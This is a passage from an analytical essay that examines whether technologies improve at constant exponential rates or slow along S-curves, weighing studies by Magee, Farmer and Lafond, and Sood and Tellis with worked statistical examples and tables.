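The figure for corn is less certain than the others. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, got values of k between 0.012 and 0.024 depending on whether they used field tests or the yields that seed companies reported in patents. The corn data also can't show whether growth is exponential. At a k of 0.012, yields rise by only 26% in 19 years, and over that range an exponential and a straight line always differ by less than 1%, which is smaller than the effect of a single bad summer.

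Some domains appear in both the 2008 study and the later dataset, which allows a rough check on whether k depends on the years covered. The two estimates of annual progress are close for capacitors, at 14.8% and 14.6% in energy per kilogram, and for electric motors, at 2.6% and 3.1%. But for batteries, Koh and Magee found 2.8% a year for 1884 to 2005, whereas the dataset gives 7.0% for 1970 to 2004. Both can be right only if batteries improved by about 1% a year before 1970 and seven times as fast afterward. The choice of data may explain part of the gap, because Benson put the rate at about 3.4% in his 2014 thesis with Magee, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*.

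### Time or effort

Foster's horizontal axis is effort, and Magee's is time. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed why it is so hard to tell which of them drives improvement. Suppose that cost, C, falls exponentially and that cumulative production, E, grows exponentially:

C = C0·exp(−kt)

E = E0·exp(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(E/E0)/g. Putting this into the first one removes time altogether:

C = C0·(E/E0)^(−k/g)

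This is an experience curve, also called Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage with every doubling of production. If k is 0.10 and g is 0.20, the exponent is −0.5 and cost falls by 29% with each doubling. The derivation doesn't assume that production affects cost, so the curve would be the same if cost fell for an unrelated reason while production happened to grow. An economist who plotted only cost against production would still find a perfect relationship and might conclude that factories learn by doing.

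In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues checked the formula on 62 technologies. They estimated k and g separately, calculated the exponent that Sahal's argument implies, and compared it with the exponent they got by fitting cost directly to production. The two exponents agreed closely. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, so either explanation could account for the data.

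An exponential trend in time and Sahal's formula can be told apart only in technologies where effort did not grow exponentially. Magee and his colleagues used the number of patents as their measure of effort. In each of the 28 domains, they tested how well performance followed time, how well patents followed time, and how well performance followed patents. In the journal version of the study, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) report an R² above 0.7 for all 28 fits of performance against time. Nine of the 28 fits of performance against patents had an R² below 0.5. Where patenting had not grown exponentially, Sahal's formula fit poorly, but performance still followed an exponential trend in time.

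Magee and colleagues concluded that time is the better variable when a technology moves through many designs, and that experience curves may suit one design made in one factory. Theodore Wright studied the single-design case in 1936 and found that the cost of particular aircraft models fell as factories built more of them. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, John Muth later argued that the cost of a fixed design eventually stops falling because the factory runs out of better ways to make it. Magee's view can therefore accommodate Foster's curve when the design doesn't change.

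Singh and colleagues go further and suggest that the exponential trend is independent of effort in the long run. The patent test doesn't establish this. Patent counts are a noisy measure of effort, while dates are known exactly, so comparing R² favors time. Counts can also change for reasons unrelated to research. Barry and colleagues found that patenting practice in hybrid corn changed from 2008, enough to make an estimate of k based on later patents unreliable. Benson and Magee also report that about 90% of the patents a domain cites belong to other domains, so much of the effort that helps a domain happens outside it.

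Figures from Magee's own 2008 talk show how much effort can grow behind a steady trend:

| Industry | Research spending, 1965 | Research spending, 2004 | Annual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | $125 million | $28 billion | 35% |
| Turbines | $150 million | $9 billion | 4% |
| Drugs | $150 million | $51 billion | Under 1% |

Magee used these figures to argue that spending doesn't explain why some technologies improve faster than others. They support him, since the three industries started with similar budgets and the one that ended up spending the most improved the least. But they provide little evidence about whether chips would have kept improving at 35% a year if spending had stayed at $125 million. Chip spending rose more than 200-fold, and only a small part of that was inflation.

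Comparisons between domains show some link between improvement rates and effort. Benson found no correlation between a domain's k and its number of patents, but Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, reported a moderate correlation of 0.38. Koh and Magee had attributed progress to "intentional activities of humans" and expected it to slow if it was no longer worthwhile.

### The group's reply on S-curves

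Singh and colleagues question the evidence for S-curves. They point out that the flattening in Christensen's disk drive components differed from firm to firm, and that the flattening Henderson saw in optical lithography did not last. Most other studies that found S-curves covered short periods. In their view, performance fluctuates around an exponential trend, so a few good years followed by a few bad ones can look like an S-curve over a short period.

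In an example from Magee's talk, a logistic curve fitted to the data in Moore's original article gives a ceiling of fewer than 10,000 transistors per chip. By 2008 chips had about a billion, so that ceiling was too low by a factor of at least 100,000. Moore assumed exponential growth and became famous for his correct forecast.

Magee also thought Moore was lucky to work on chips. They improved tenfold in about three and a half years, so the trend was soon visible. An engineer working on batteries or turbines would have needed a career of around 40 years to see as much change.

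The chip example is a strong argument against estimating a ceiling from early data, though chips may still have one. The early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about where the curve will end, so a small change in the first few points can move the estimated ceiling by orders of magnitude.

Part of an S-curve can pass for an exponential, as the first 24 years of the logistic in the background section do, just as part of a wandering exponential can pass for an S-curve. The group's series have a median length of 35 years, which is long for this literature but not long compared with the lives of engines or motors. Disk density grew slowly for 13 years from 2012, and someone who believes in constant rates could call that a short stretch too. No slowdown can refute the claim of constant rates unless its proponents specify in advance how long a slowdown must last to count.

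### What a high R² can hide

The group relies mainly on the R² of its fitted lines to show that improvement is exponential. When a technology has improved a hundredfold, nearly any rising line will account for most of the variation in performance, even if the true path bends.

We can measure the logistic curve from the background section every 12 years, using a ceiling of 100, a starting value of 1 and an r of 0.10.

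| Year | Performance | Improvement rate | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.9% | 1.1 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 9.7% | 3.1 |
| 24 | 10.0 | 9.0% | 8.6 |
| 36 | 27.0 | 7.3% | 23.8 |
| 48 | 55.1 | 4.5% | 65.7 |

The improvement rate falls by more than half, yet a straight line fitted to the logarithms has an R² of 0.99, as high as the best fit in Triulzi and Magee's data. The line gives a k of 0.084, which is too low for the early years and nearly twice the true rate at the end. Extending the line to year 72 gives a performance of about 500, but the true value is 93 and the limit is 100.

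More extreme slowdowns also pass. The table below applies the same regression to three invented technologies, without any noise.

| True path | Measurements | Fitted k | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, years 0 to 48 | 5 | 0.084 | 0.99 |
| The same logistic, years 0 to 96 | 9 | 0.047 | 0.85 |
| k of 0.10 for 30 years, then no improvement for 20 | 11 | 0.064 | 0.875 |

By year 96 the logistic has traced a complete S-curve, reaching 99% of its ceiling and improving by less than 0.1% a year. An exponential fit to it still has an R² above 0.7, the threshold Magee and colleagues use for a high-quality fit. A technology that stopped improving two decades ago also passes that threshold. If the analyst kept only the points that set a new record, the fit for the stalled technology would have a k of 0.10 and an R² of 1.

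We can't tell from R² whether the 30 domains are really S-curves. The 2016 article warns that even its best fits are imperfect, and recommends treating the exponential as a foundation for "more complex (but nearly exponential) relationships".

A better test would check whether the measurements curve away from the fitted line. In the five-point example, the first and last measurements fall below the line and the middle three lie above it, as they would in a slowdown. An analyst could also fit the two halves of each series separately, or add a squared term to the regression and check whether its coefficient is negative.

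A single domain's data will rarely be enough to detect a slowdown. Half of the domains have 11 data points or fewer, and two of them, 3D printing and fuel cells, have five each. Suppose a domain follows the logistic above for 48 years and has 12 points, with scatter typical of the dataset (the median R² is about 0.93). Its improvement rate would be nearly three percentage points lower in the second half than in the first, but the standard error of that difference would be about as large, so most analysts would rightly see no evidence of a slowdown.

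Averaging over all 30 domains would shrink the standard error by a factor of more than five compared with a single domain, so a slowdown of that size would be clear if most domains shared it. Triulzi and Magee have published every observation, including those that set no record and those from before 1976, so anyone can run this test.

The group has good evidence against a slowdown in its fastest domains. At the measured rate, transistors per chip rose more than 200,000-fold between 1972 and 2006, and the exponential fit has an R² of 0.97. A logistic curve could produce that growth only if its ceiling were very far above the number of transistors per chip for most of the period, so any limit did not slow chips much during those 34 years. Motors, engines and batteries improved far less, so their exponential fits are much weaker evidence against a logistic curve.

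### Where the series stop

Only three of the 30 series, those for hybrid corn, milling machines and wind turbines, contain data from after 2009. The 2020 release did not extend the original 28 series, which still contain the data that Benson and Magee used in 2015. Some of those series had ended long before 2015.

Aircraft have one of the best fits in the dataset, with an R² of 0.98, but their series ends in 1975. At a k of 0.122, passenger-miles per hour should have grown about 500-fold by 2026. Airliners fly no faster now than they did in 1975, so the largest would need about 200,000 seats, compared with around 400 on a jumbo jet then. Progress on this metric has instead nearly stopped. Airlines had little use for bigger planes, and fuel burn and safety kept improving, but the group itself chose to measure passenger-miles per hour.

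Superconductors have the worst fit, and their series ends in 1995, seven years into a plateau in the record temperature that AI Impacts dates from 1988 to 2015. The magnetic storage series ends in 2003, near the end of the fastest period of improvement for disks and nine years before the slowest began.

An early end date doesn't always mean that a series missed a slowdown. The photolithography series stops in 1986, but optical tools went on printing narrower lines for decades. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended Koh and Magee's series for computing power per dollar with prices and test results for newer processors. It found that the exponential trend had continued for some years after their data ended, though the institute thought it unclear how much longer it could.

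In *Is Moore's Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam originally gave the improvement of solar panels in watts per dollar as roughly 7.5% a year, and later revised the figure to 14% a year over 37 years. If new data nearly doubled the average over such a long period, solar panels must have improved much faster in recent years than in earlier ones. A forecaster who relied on the dataset's k of 0.095 would have been too pessimistic about solar power and far too optimistic about aircraft.

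The group's later work covered more technologies instead of following the same ones for longer. The 30 measured domains account for less than 15% of US patents, so Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate k for 1,757 domains. Their method is based on the 30 measured rates and gives each domain a single value of k. The estimates may well be useful for ranking technologies, but they can't be evidence that k is constant because the method assumes it is.

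Koh and Magee's century-long series on information technology are better suited to the question. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) re-examined six of them in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* and argued that growth had been faster than exponential. If so, k rose over time rather than staying constant, and information technology improved at a higher percentage rate late in the record than in the days of the telegraph.

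## Statistical tests and forecasting contests

Testing a curve fitted to old data against later years is a harder test than measuring how well it fits the old data. Two groups have done this for many technologies. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, François Lafond and others at the Santa Fe Institute and Oxford found that a constant improvement rate forecasts costs fairly well. Ashish Sood, Gerard Tellis and colleagues, who work mainly in business schools, found that a constant rate forecasts product performance worse than assuming no change.

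### Rival laws for falling costs

In 2013 Nagy and colleagues tested several laws for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each law to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. The laws make different predictions for an old industry whose annual output has stopped growing.

| Law | What cost depends on | Improvement rate once annual output stops growing |
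|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | Stays the same |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Falls gradually towards zero |
| Goddard | Annual production | Drops to zero at once |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Falls gradually towards zero |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Falls to the part that depends on time |

"Moore's law" here means any constant rate of improvement, not just the rate for chips. The sixth law was a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag.

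Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. Moore's did somewhat worse at long horizons, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. Nordhaus's model fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer and refined sugar were among the easiest technologies to forecast.

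The slightly better performance of Wright's law provides little evidence about ageing, because Sahal's relationship makes the two laws nearly identical for these technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors are usually similar in size and in the same direction.

Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when output levels off. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and a factory makes the same quantity every year. Under Wright's law, the annual rate of improvement, k, is then 0.32 divided by the number of years of production, which is 3.2% after ten years and 0.8% after forty. Under Moore's law, k would stay constant. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few such industries to test this.

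The contest shows that a constant k forecasts about as well as some reasonable alternatives. It didn't test a logistic or any other S-curve, since none of the six laws has a ceiling.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond changed the way the constant-rate model treats surprises. In an ordinary regression, cost follows a fixed line, and a bad year has no effect on later years. In their model, each year's cost starts from the previous year's:

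ln C(t) = ln C(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where C is cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost) and n is a random shock. For a technology that is getting cheaper, μ is negative and k is its size.

Suppose a product costs $100, the drift is −0.10, and a materials shortage adds a shock of 0.20 in the first year.

| Year | Shock | Cost if it returns to a fixed line | Cost in a random walk |
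|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | +0.20 | $110.50 | $110.50 |
| 2 | 0 | $81.90 | $100 |
| 3 | 0 | $74.10 | $90.50 |
| 5 | 0 | $60.70 | $74.10 |

In the random walk, the improvement rate recovers at once, but the product stays 22% more expensive than it would have been without the shortage. Random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average than fixed-line forecasts, especially at short horizons.

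This model can be used to estimate how often plateaus would occur if the rate of improvement were constant. Solar panels had a drift of about −0.10 and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond also found that a bad year tends to follow another bad year. With the persistence they estimated, panels would be no cheaper at the end than at the start in about 13% of five-year periods, 6% of ten-year periods and 1% of twenty-year periods. Short plateaus in a technology like this one therefore need no special explanation, but plateaus of 20 years or more probably do.

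### How large the errors were

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, each up to 20 years ahead and each based on only the previous five yearly changes in cost. Without persistence in the shocks, the model implies that the expected squared error is about

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from getting the drift wrong, and it grows faster because that mistake repeats every year. There is also a correction for having to estimate K.

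The forecast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond removed that gap by allowing for persistence in the shocks. After they also scaled the errors by each technology's volatility, the errors for all the technologies matched a single predicted distribution.

This result is impressive for such a simple model, but it shows only that the model predicts the size of its errors well, and those errors can still be large. In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt. Using 33 years of past changes, the model gives a median forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from roughly $0.02 to $1.18. If the improvement rate had halved in 2013, the 2030 price would be about $0.35, near the middle of the range. Even if panels had stopped improving, the price would have stayed at $0.82, which is still within the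 range.

### Whether the drift changes with age

Farmer and Lafond report no test of whether the drift changes as a technology ages, but two of their results are relevant to the question.

Farmer and Lafond checked how forecast accuracy depends on the amount of past data used. More data always help if drifts are constant, but if drifts change, a forecaster may do better to ignore old data. As the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 years, errors fell about as much as a constant drift implies. They took this as evidence that the process is stable.

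The test could easily miss a gradual slowdown. If k falls steadily from 0.10 to 0.05 over 40 years, it drops by 0.00125 a year. The middle of a 16-year window is six years older than the middle of a 4-year window, so the longer window overstates the current k by an extra 0.0075. But if the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10, the longer window cuts the random error in the estimated drift from 0.05 to 0.025. The 16-year window is therefore clearly more accurate, even though the improvement rate is halving.

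The forecasts' bias is more relevant to whether improvement rates decline. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias toward optimism or pessimism. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted. This is what one would expect if rates decline, since a slowdown should be easier to see over 15 years than over five. However, fewer technologies have enough data for such long forecasts, so a handful of them could be responsible for the result.

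The choice of technologies probably makes this bias look smaller than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record. Those 13 include US corn, refined cane sugar, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies would keep improving. The test is also more likely to exclude technologies that improved early and then stalled.

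About three-quarters of the remaining 53 series are for chemicals and metals. Many of these cover only 10 to 20 years, and most of the chemical series end by 1972. A rate could be constant over such a period and still decline over a century. Farmer and Lafond suggest that constant rates may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less, because computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods.

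### A test that allows rates to rise or fall

The evidence about computers comes partly from the 2011 study of Koh and Magee's six series on information storage, transport and processing. Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves in which one number, λ, controls how the improvement rate depends on performance. Their equation implies that

k = β·Q^(−λ)

where Q is performance and β is a constant. If λ is zero, growth is exponential. If λ is negative, k rises as the technology improves, and if λ is positive, k falls.

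| λ | What happens to k when performance rises tenfold |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | Rises by 26% |
| 0 | Stays the same |
| 0.1 | Falls by 21% |
| 1 | Falls by 90% |

The test could have detected a slowdown, which makes it better suited to the question than a contest between laws that all fit the same data. λ was statistically significantly below zero for all six metrics, meaning that doubling times had shortened, in most cases over a period going back to the nineteenth century.

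A negative λ can't hold forever, because the equation then predicts infinite performance at some date. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign that the trend must eventually break. They also fitted two exponentials joined at a date estimated from the data, and the pair matched the data about as well as the smoothly accelerating curve. Information technology may therefore have shifted once from a slower constant rate of improvement to a faster one. The economist William Nordhaus had reported such a shift in computing around the Second World War.

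Each series covers a whole function rather than a single design. The storage series, for example, runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. Rising rates don't show that punch cards or tape improved faster as they aged, because newer designs that improved faster could account for the whole acceleration. The series also include only record results, and Nagy and colleagues judged the curves by their fit to past data rather than by forecasts. The result is good evidence against one constant k for information technology over a century, but weak evidence about how a technology's improvement rate changes as it ages.

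### Falling rates without a ceiling

The same family gives additive growth when λ is 1, as with corn yields. Thomas Philippon argues for this pattern in whole economies, but his method is relevant here because it includes forecasts.

Jones and colleagues found that US productivity, set to 1 in 1947, rose by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and about 1% after 60. They fitted an additive and an exponential model to the years from 1947 to 1983 and extended both to 2019. Productivity stayed close to the additive forecast but fell well short of the exponential one. Under the additive model, the slowdown that has puzzled economists for decades needs no special cause. In a comparison across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

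However, the yearly gain has changed over time. In the longer US record, with productivity set to 1 in 1890, the estimated gain was about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. Philippon also finds increases around 1650 and 1830. The percentage rate therefore falls for decades and then jumps. Philippon suggests that these breaks may occur at random. The Roots of Progress finds this unsatisfying because random breaks don't explain why growth over the very long run has been faster than linear.

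Jones and colleagues also give a rule for how long it takes to tell the two shapes apart. If a quantity grows at a rate g and each measurement has an error of σ, the forecasts differ by two standard errors after roughly

√(4σ) / g

years. With an error of 1% and growth of 2%, that is ten years. For corn yields, with growth of 1.5% a year and weather that can easily shift a harvest by 10%, it takes about 40 years. For transistors per chip, which grew at a k of 0.36, a 10% error would hide the difference for less than two years.

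Additive growth does not fit chips. Adding 36% of the 1972 transistor count each year would have raised the count about 13-fold by 2006, but it actually rose more than 200,000-fold. For crops, motors and other slow technologies, additive growth remains a serious alternative to both the exponential and the S-curve. Because additive growth also makes the percentage rate fall, a falling rate in one of these technologies does not necessarily mean that a ceiling is near.

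### Steps and waits

The forecasting studies from Santa Fe and Oxford used costs, which usually change a little every year, whereas the performance of the best product on the market often stays the same for several years. In 2005 Sood and Tellis examined 14 technologies and found that performance rose in irregular steps with long waits between them, rather than following a single S-curve.

Sood and colleagues turned this observation into a forecasting model in 2012. One part predicts the size of the next step, and the other predicts the wait before it. Both combine a technology's own history with the average for all technologies, so the model can forecast even a technology with no history. Dividing the average step by the average wait gives a long-run improvement rate.

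| Technology | Average step | Average wait (years) | k from steps and waits | k from an exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 12% | 19.7 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LEDs | 40% | 3.6 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Conventional batteries | 40% | 5.7 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Liquid-crystal monitors | 65% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Magnetic storage | 42% | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

If the average step size and the average wait between steps stay the same, performance rises in steps around a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The step-and-wait model therefore differs from the exponential mainly in its forecasts for the next few years. Over several decades, both can describe the same constant rate of improvement.

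The model can also represent ageing, by letting steps shrink and the waits between them lengthen. Technologies with more past steps had shorter waits, and their steps were not significantly smaller. Foster would predict the opposite. The test is imperfect, because technologies that improve frequently accumulate many steps quickly, and the model may not fully correct for this.

Competition had the effect that Foster's side would expect. When more technologies competed in a market, steps were smaller and waits were longer. Since rivals tend to accumulate, an old technology could slow down for this reason even if its engineers were far from any physical limit. (The same model found that technologies introduced later improved faster.)

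### The five-year contest

Sood and colleagues tested their model on 25 technologies in six markets: lamps, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They withheld the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and used each model to forecast them. All the curves started from the last known performance, so no model had a better starting point.

The contest had two versions. In one, the models used only past performance. In the other, they also used information such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies.

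| Model | Median error, past performance only | Median error, with added information |
|---|---|---|
| Step-and-wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass, an S-curve designed for product sales | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

If these errors are in natural logarithms, the scale Sood and colleagues used for fitting, the median exponential forecast was off by a factor of about 1.57, the median logistic forecast by about 1.31, and a forecast of no change by about 1.27.

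The logistic's advantage over the exponential disappears in the version with added information, where the exponential had the smaller error for 12 technologies and the logistic for ten, with three ties. The exponential did better for all four printer technologies and for four of the five kinds of lamp. These results give little support to S-curves, which beat the exponential only in the simpler version, where they lost to a horizontal line.

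### Why standing still was a good forecast

A forecast of no change can win a five-year contest even when a technology's long-run rate of improvement is constant. Suppose performance rises by 0.5 on the logarithmic scale (65%) about once every five years, so k is 0.10. One forecaster knows this rate exactly and predicts steady growth, while another predicts no change.

| When the next step comes | Average error of steady growth | Average error of no change |
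|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Year 3 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Year 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After year 5 | 0.30 | 0 |

A forecaster who knows the true rate loses to the no-change forecast whenever the step comes late. Over 20 years, though, the technology would probably take about four steps, and the no-change forecast would be too low by a factor of around seven.

Scoring by median error further favors flat forecasts. If just over half the technologies don't change, a forecast of no change has a median error of zero, however much the others improve. Early in the contest, the step-and-wait model with added information had a median error of zero in both 2005 and 2006, which is plausible only if at least half the technologies hadn't changed.

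The data also show more flat years than the technologies had. Sood and colleagues recorded only products on sale, so laboratory progress didn't count until a company sold it. When records were missing for some years, they filled those years in as flat if a later record showed no change in performance, and left them out if it did. About 11% of the technology-years are missing for this reason. The rule avoids inventing data, but it keeps flat years and discards some years of improvement.

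Several of the metrics also have limited room to improve. Lamp efficiency is measured in lumens per watt, and no lamp can exceed 683. Monitors and printers have no such strict limit, but buyers have little reason to pay for more dots per inch once they can't see the difference. None of the metrics includes price, so a printer that halves in price without printing more finely counts as no improvement. Farmer and Lafond would count it as a large one.

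All 25 tests cover the same five years, which include the financial crisis of 2008. If companies delayed new products because of the recession, the delays would have made the flat forecast more accurate in several markets at once. Some technologies were also very new. One type of monitor came onto the market in 2004, one year before its test began. The contest therefore provides much less evidence about long-run rates than one would expect from 25 technologies and 804 technology-years.

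### Why the two groups disagree

The two sets of studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result.

| | Farmer and Lafond | Sood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Cost per unit after inflation | Best performance on sale, ignoring price |
| Horizon | Up to 20 years | Up to 5 years |
| Technologies | Those with significant improvement | Competing technologies, including declining ones |
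| Score | Squared error relative to each technology's volatility | Median absolute error |
| Models with a ceiling | None | Logistic, Bass and Gompertz |

The two groups measured similar rates. For magnetic storage, Sood and colleagues' exponential fit gives a k of 0.31, and Magee's group found 0.32 with a slightly different metric. For batteries, the figures are 0.06 and 0.07. They disagree mostly about whether such a rate is useful for predicting the next few years.

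Part of the disagreement is also about wording. When Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's law doesn't generalise, they mainly mean that most technologies don't double every 18 months. Farmer and Lafond would agree, because in their version of the law each technology has its own rate. Sood and colleagues also criticise smooth curves in general, and their evidence on that point is stronger, at least for products over short periods.

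The choice of technologies biases the two results in opposite directions. Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that had failed to improve. Sood and colleagues included cathode-ray monitors, dot-matrix printers and incandescent lamps, which newer products were replacing at the time. A company that expects to stop making a product has little reason to improve it. We can't tell from either sample how often improvement slows in a typical technology.

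The random-walk model can also explain why a no-change forecast sometimes beats a trend. If shocks are independent, using an estimated drift reduces the expected squared error only when

k > K / √m

Solar panels pass this test even with five years of data, since their k of 0.10 exceeds their K / √m of 0.07. Primary aluminium, with a k of 0.02 and a K of 0.08, passes only with more than 16 years of data. When a technology improves slowly and erratically, a forecaster may be right to ignore the trend even if it is real and constant.

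### Adoption curves and a test for ageing

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of Oxford's time-series work on technology. The same group has since studied S-curves in adoption. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) assembles data on 120 mature technologies to test whether their growth follows a common process. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds biases in the standard ways of estimating such curves, and notes that energy forecasts have repeatedly underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

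Researchers could also match data on mature technologies to cost histories to help settle whether k falls once output levels off, as Wright's law predicts, or stays constant. The 2013 data on 62 technologies could not settle this.

A more direct test would pool all the cost series and estimate how the yearly change in cost varies with a technology's age, but it would probably be inconclusive with the existing data. With 53 series of about 18 years each, yearly shocks of 0.10 and the persistence that Farmer and Lafond found, the standard error on the yearly change in the improvement rate, k, would be about 0.0009. If k halved from 0.10 to 0.05 over 40 years, it would fall by 0.00125 a year, so the test would often miss the decline.

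Lengthening the series would reduce the standard error much more than adding new ones. Quadrupling the number of series would halve the error, while quadrupling the length of each would cut it to an eighth. The chemical series that stop in 1972 are an obvious place to start, since factories still make most of these chemicals and another half-century of prices should exist.

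## Whether younger technologies improve faster

Tracking one technology as it ages can take a century of data. Comparing old technologies with young ones is much quicker, and several researchers who did so found that the young ones improve faster. That could be true even if no technology ever slowed down, so the finding does not confirm Foster's view.

### Age, cohort and period effects

In Triulzi and Magee's published data, incandescent lighting has an improvement rate (k) of 0.045 and LEDs have a rate of 0.362. If each technology's rate were constant, a comparison in 1990 would show the older one improving one-eighth as fast as the younger one, although neither had slowed.

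If younger technologies improve faster because of when they first appeared, that is a cohort effect. An age effect is a change in a technology's improvement rate as it gets older. A period effect comes from the current date and changes the rates of old and new technologies together, as a war or cheaper computers might.

| Effect | What k depends on | What incandescent lamps would show |
|---|---|---|
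| Age | Years since introduction | A high k at first, then a decline |
| Cohort | Year of introduction | A low k throughout |
| Period | Current year | A k that rises and falls along with that of LEDs |

Age alone can't explain the gap between the two lamps' improvement rates. The rates above use different metrics (light per dollar for incandescent lamps, light per lamp for LEDs), but Sood and colleagues measured both technologies in lumens per watt and still got 0.02 for incandescent lamps and 0.13 for LEDs. If incandescent lamps had improved at 0.13 for their first 40 years, roughly as LEDs did, they would have become about 180 times as efficient by 1919. At a k of 0.02, they become about 13 times as efficient in 130 years.

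The three effects are hard to separate even with good data, because the current year is always the year of introduction plus the age. If ageing lowers each technology's k by 0.001 a year while better tools raise it by 0.001 a year, each k stays constant, and a technology introduced 50 years after another has a k that is 0.05 higher. A pure cohort effect would produce the same data. The difference would appear only if tools stopped improving, because ageing would then make every technology's k fall.

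### Old and new series among the thirty domains

The simplest comparison is to divide Magee's thirty domains by the year their performance data begin. The seven series that start before 1930 have a median k of 0.057, and the other 23 have a median of 0.271, nearly five times as high.

However, a data series often begins long after the technology does. The battery and fuel cell series both start in 1970, but Sood and colleagues date the first batteries to 1780 and the first fuel cells to 1838. Capacitors, flywheels, milling machines, wind turbines, radio and superconductors also existed before 1930, though their series start later. Moving these eight domains to the older group leaves a large gap between the older and younger groups.

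| Comparison | Median k, older group | Median k, younger group |
|---|---|---|
| By first year of data | 0.057 (7 domains) | 0.271 (23 domains) |
| After moving eight older technologies | 0.092 (15 domains) | 0.330 (15 domains) |
| By first year of data, without information technologies | 0.053 (6 domains) | 0.095 (12 domains) |

The kind of technology matters more. Eleven of the 23 later series measure how well people can capture, store, send or process information, but only one of the seven early series does. Without those 12 series, the later ones improve less than twice as fast as the early ones. Koh and Magee's records show a similar gap between information and energy technologies. Making both corrections would leave only five young domains, too few to settle whether younger technologies improve faster. Their rates range from 0.012 for hybrid corn to 0.376 for 3D printing.

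Technologies may improve at different rates partly because of how their parts interact. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, counted six keywords in the patents of 27 domains to estimate how often a change to one part affects others. Domains with fewer such interactions improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.002), which accounts for about 31% of the variation in k. An engine could therefore improve more slowly than a chip at every age.

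The comparison also doesn't show how fast the old technologies improved when they were young, and some of their rates cover only the years after 1976. Researchers are more likely to notice a new technology if it improves quickly. A new technology that improves by 2% a year gains less than 50% in performance over 20 years, so it would attract few studies. The electric motor has improved slowly too, but it has a long record because it has been important for a century.

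### Later arrivals in six markets

Sood and colleagues compared technologies by year of introduction, which is closer to when a technology began than the first year of its data series. Using a step-and-wait model, they found that technologies introduced later improved in larger steps with shorter waits. The logarithm of the growth rate also correlated with the year of introduction, at over 0.6. The model's estimates look extremely precise, but each technology has only one year of introduction, so the evidence consists of 25 data points rather than hundreds of separate steps.

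Most of the difference lies between technologies from before and after 1950. The median k from the exponential fits is 0.06 for the seven technologies introduced before 1950, 0.21 for the nine introduced from 1950 to 1979, and 0.12 for the nine introduced from 1980 on. These figures don't show the trend continuing after 1979, but it may be, because some of the newest technologies had only a few years of data.

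Comparing technologies within one market is more informative because the metric stays the same. The table lists the technologies in each market from oldest to youngest.

| Market | k from exponential fits |
|---|---|
| Lamps | Incandescent 0.02, arc discharge 0.03, gas discharge 0.02, LED 0.13, microwave 0.01 |
| Car batteries | Galvanic cell 0.06, fuel cell 0.10, flow cell 0.02 |
| Computer memory | Magnetic 0.31, optical 0.12, magneto-optical 0.24, holographic 0.12, semiconductor 0.26 |
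| Monitors | Cathode-ray 0.19, liquid-crystal 0.21, organic LED 0.11, plasma 0.20, liquid crystal on silicon 0.02 |
| Printers | Dot-matrix 0.07, inkjet 0.32, laser 0.19, thermal 0.29 |
| Data transfer | Copper 0.38, optical fibre 0.44, wireless 0.60 |

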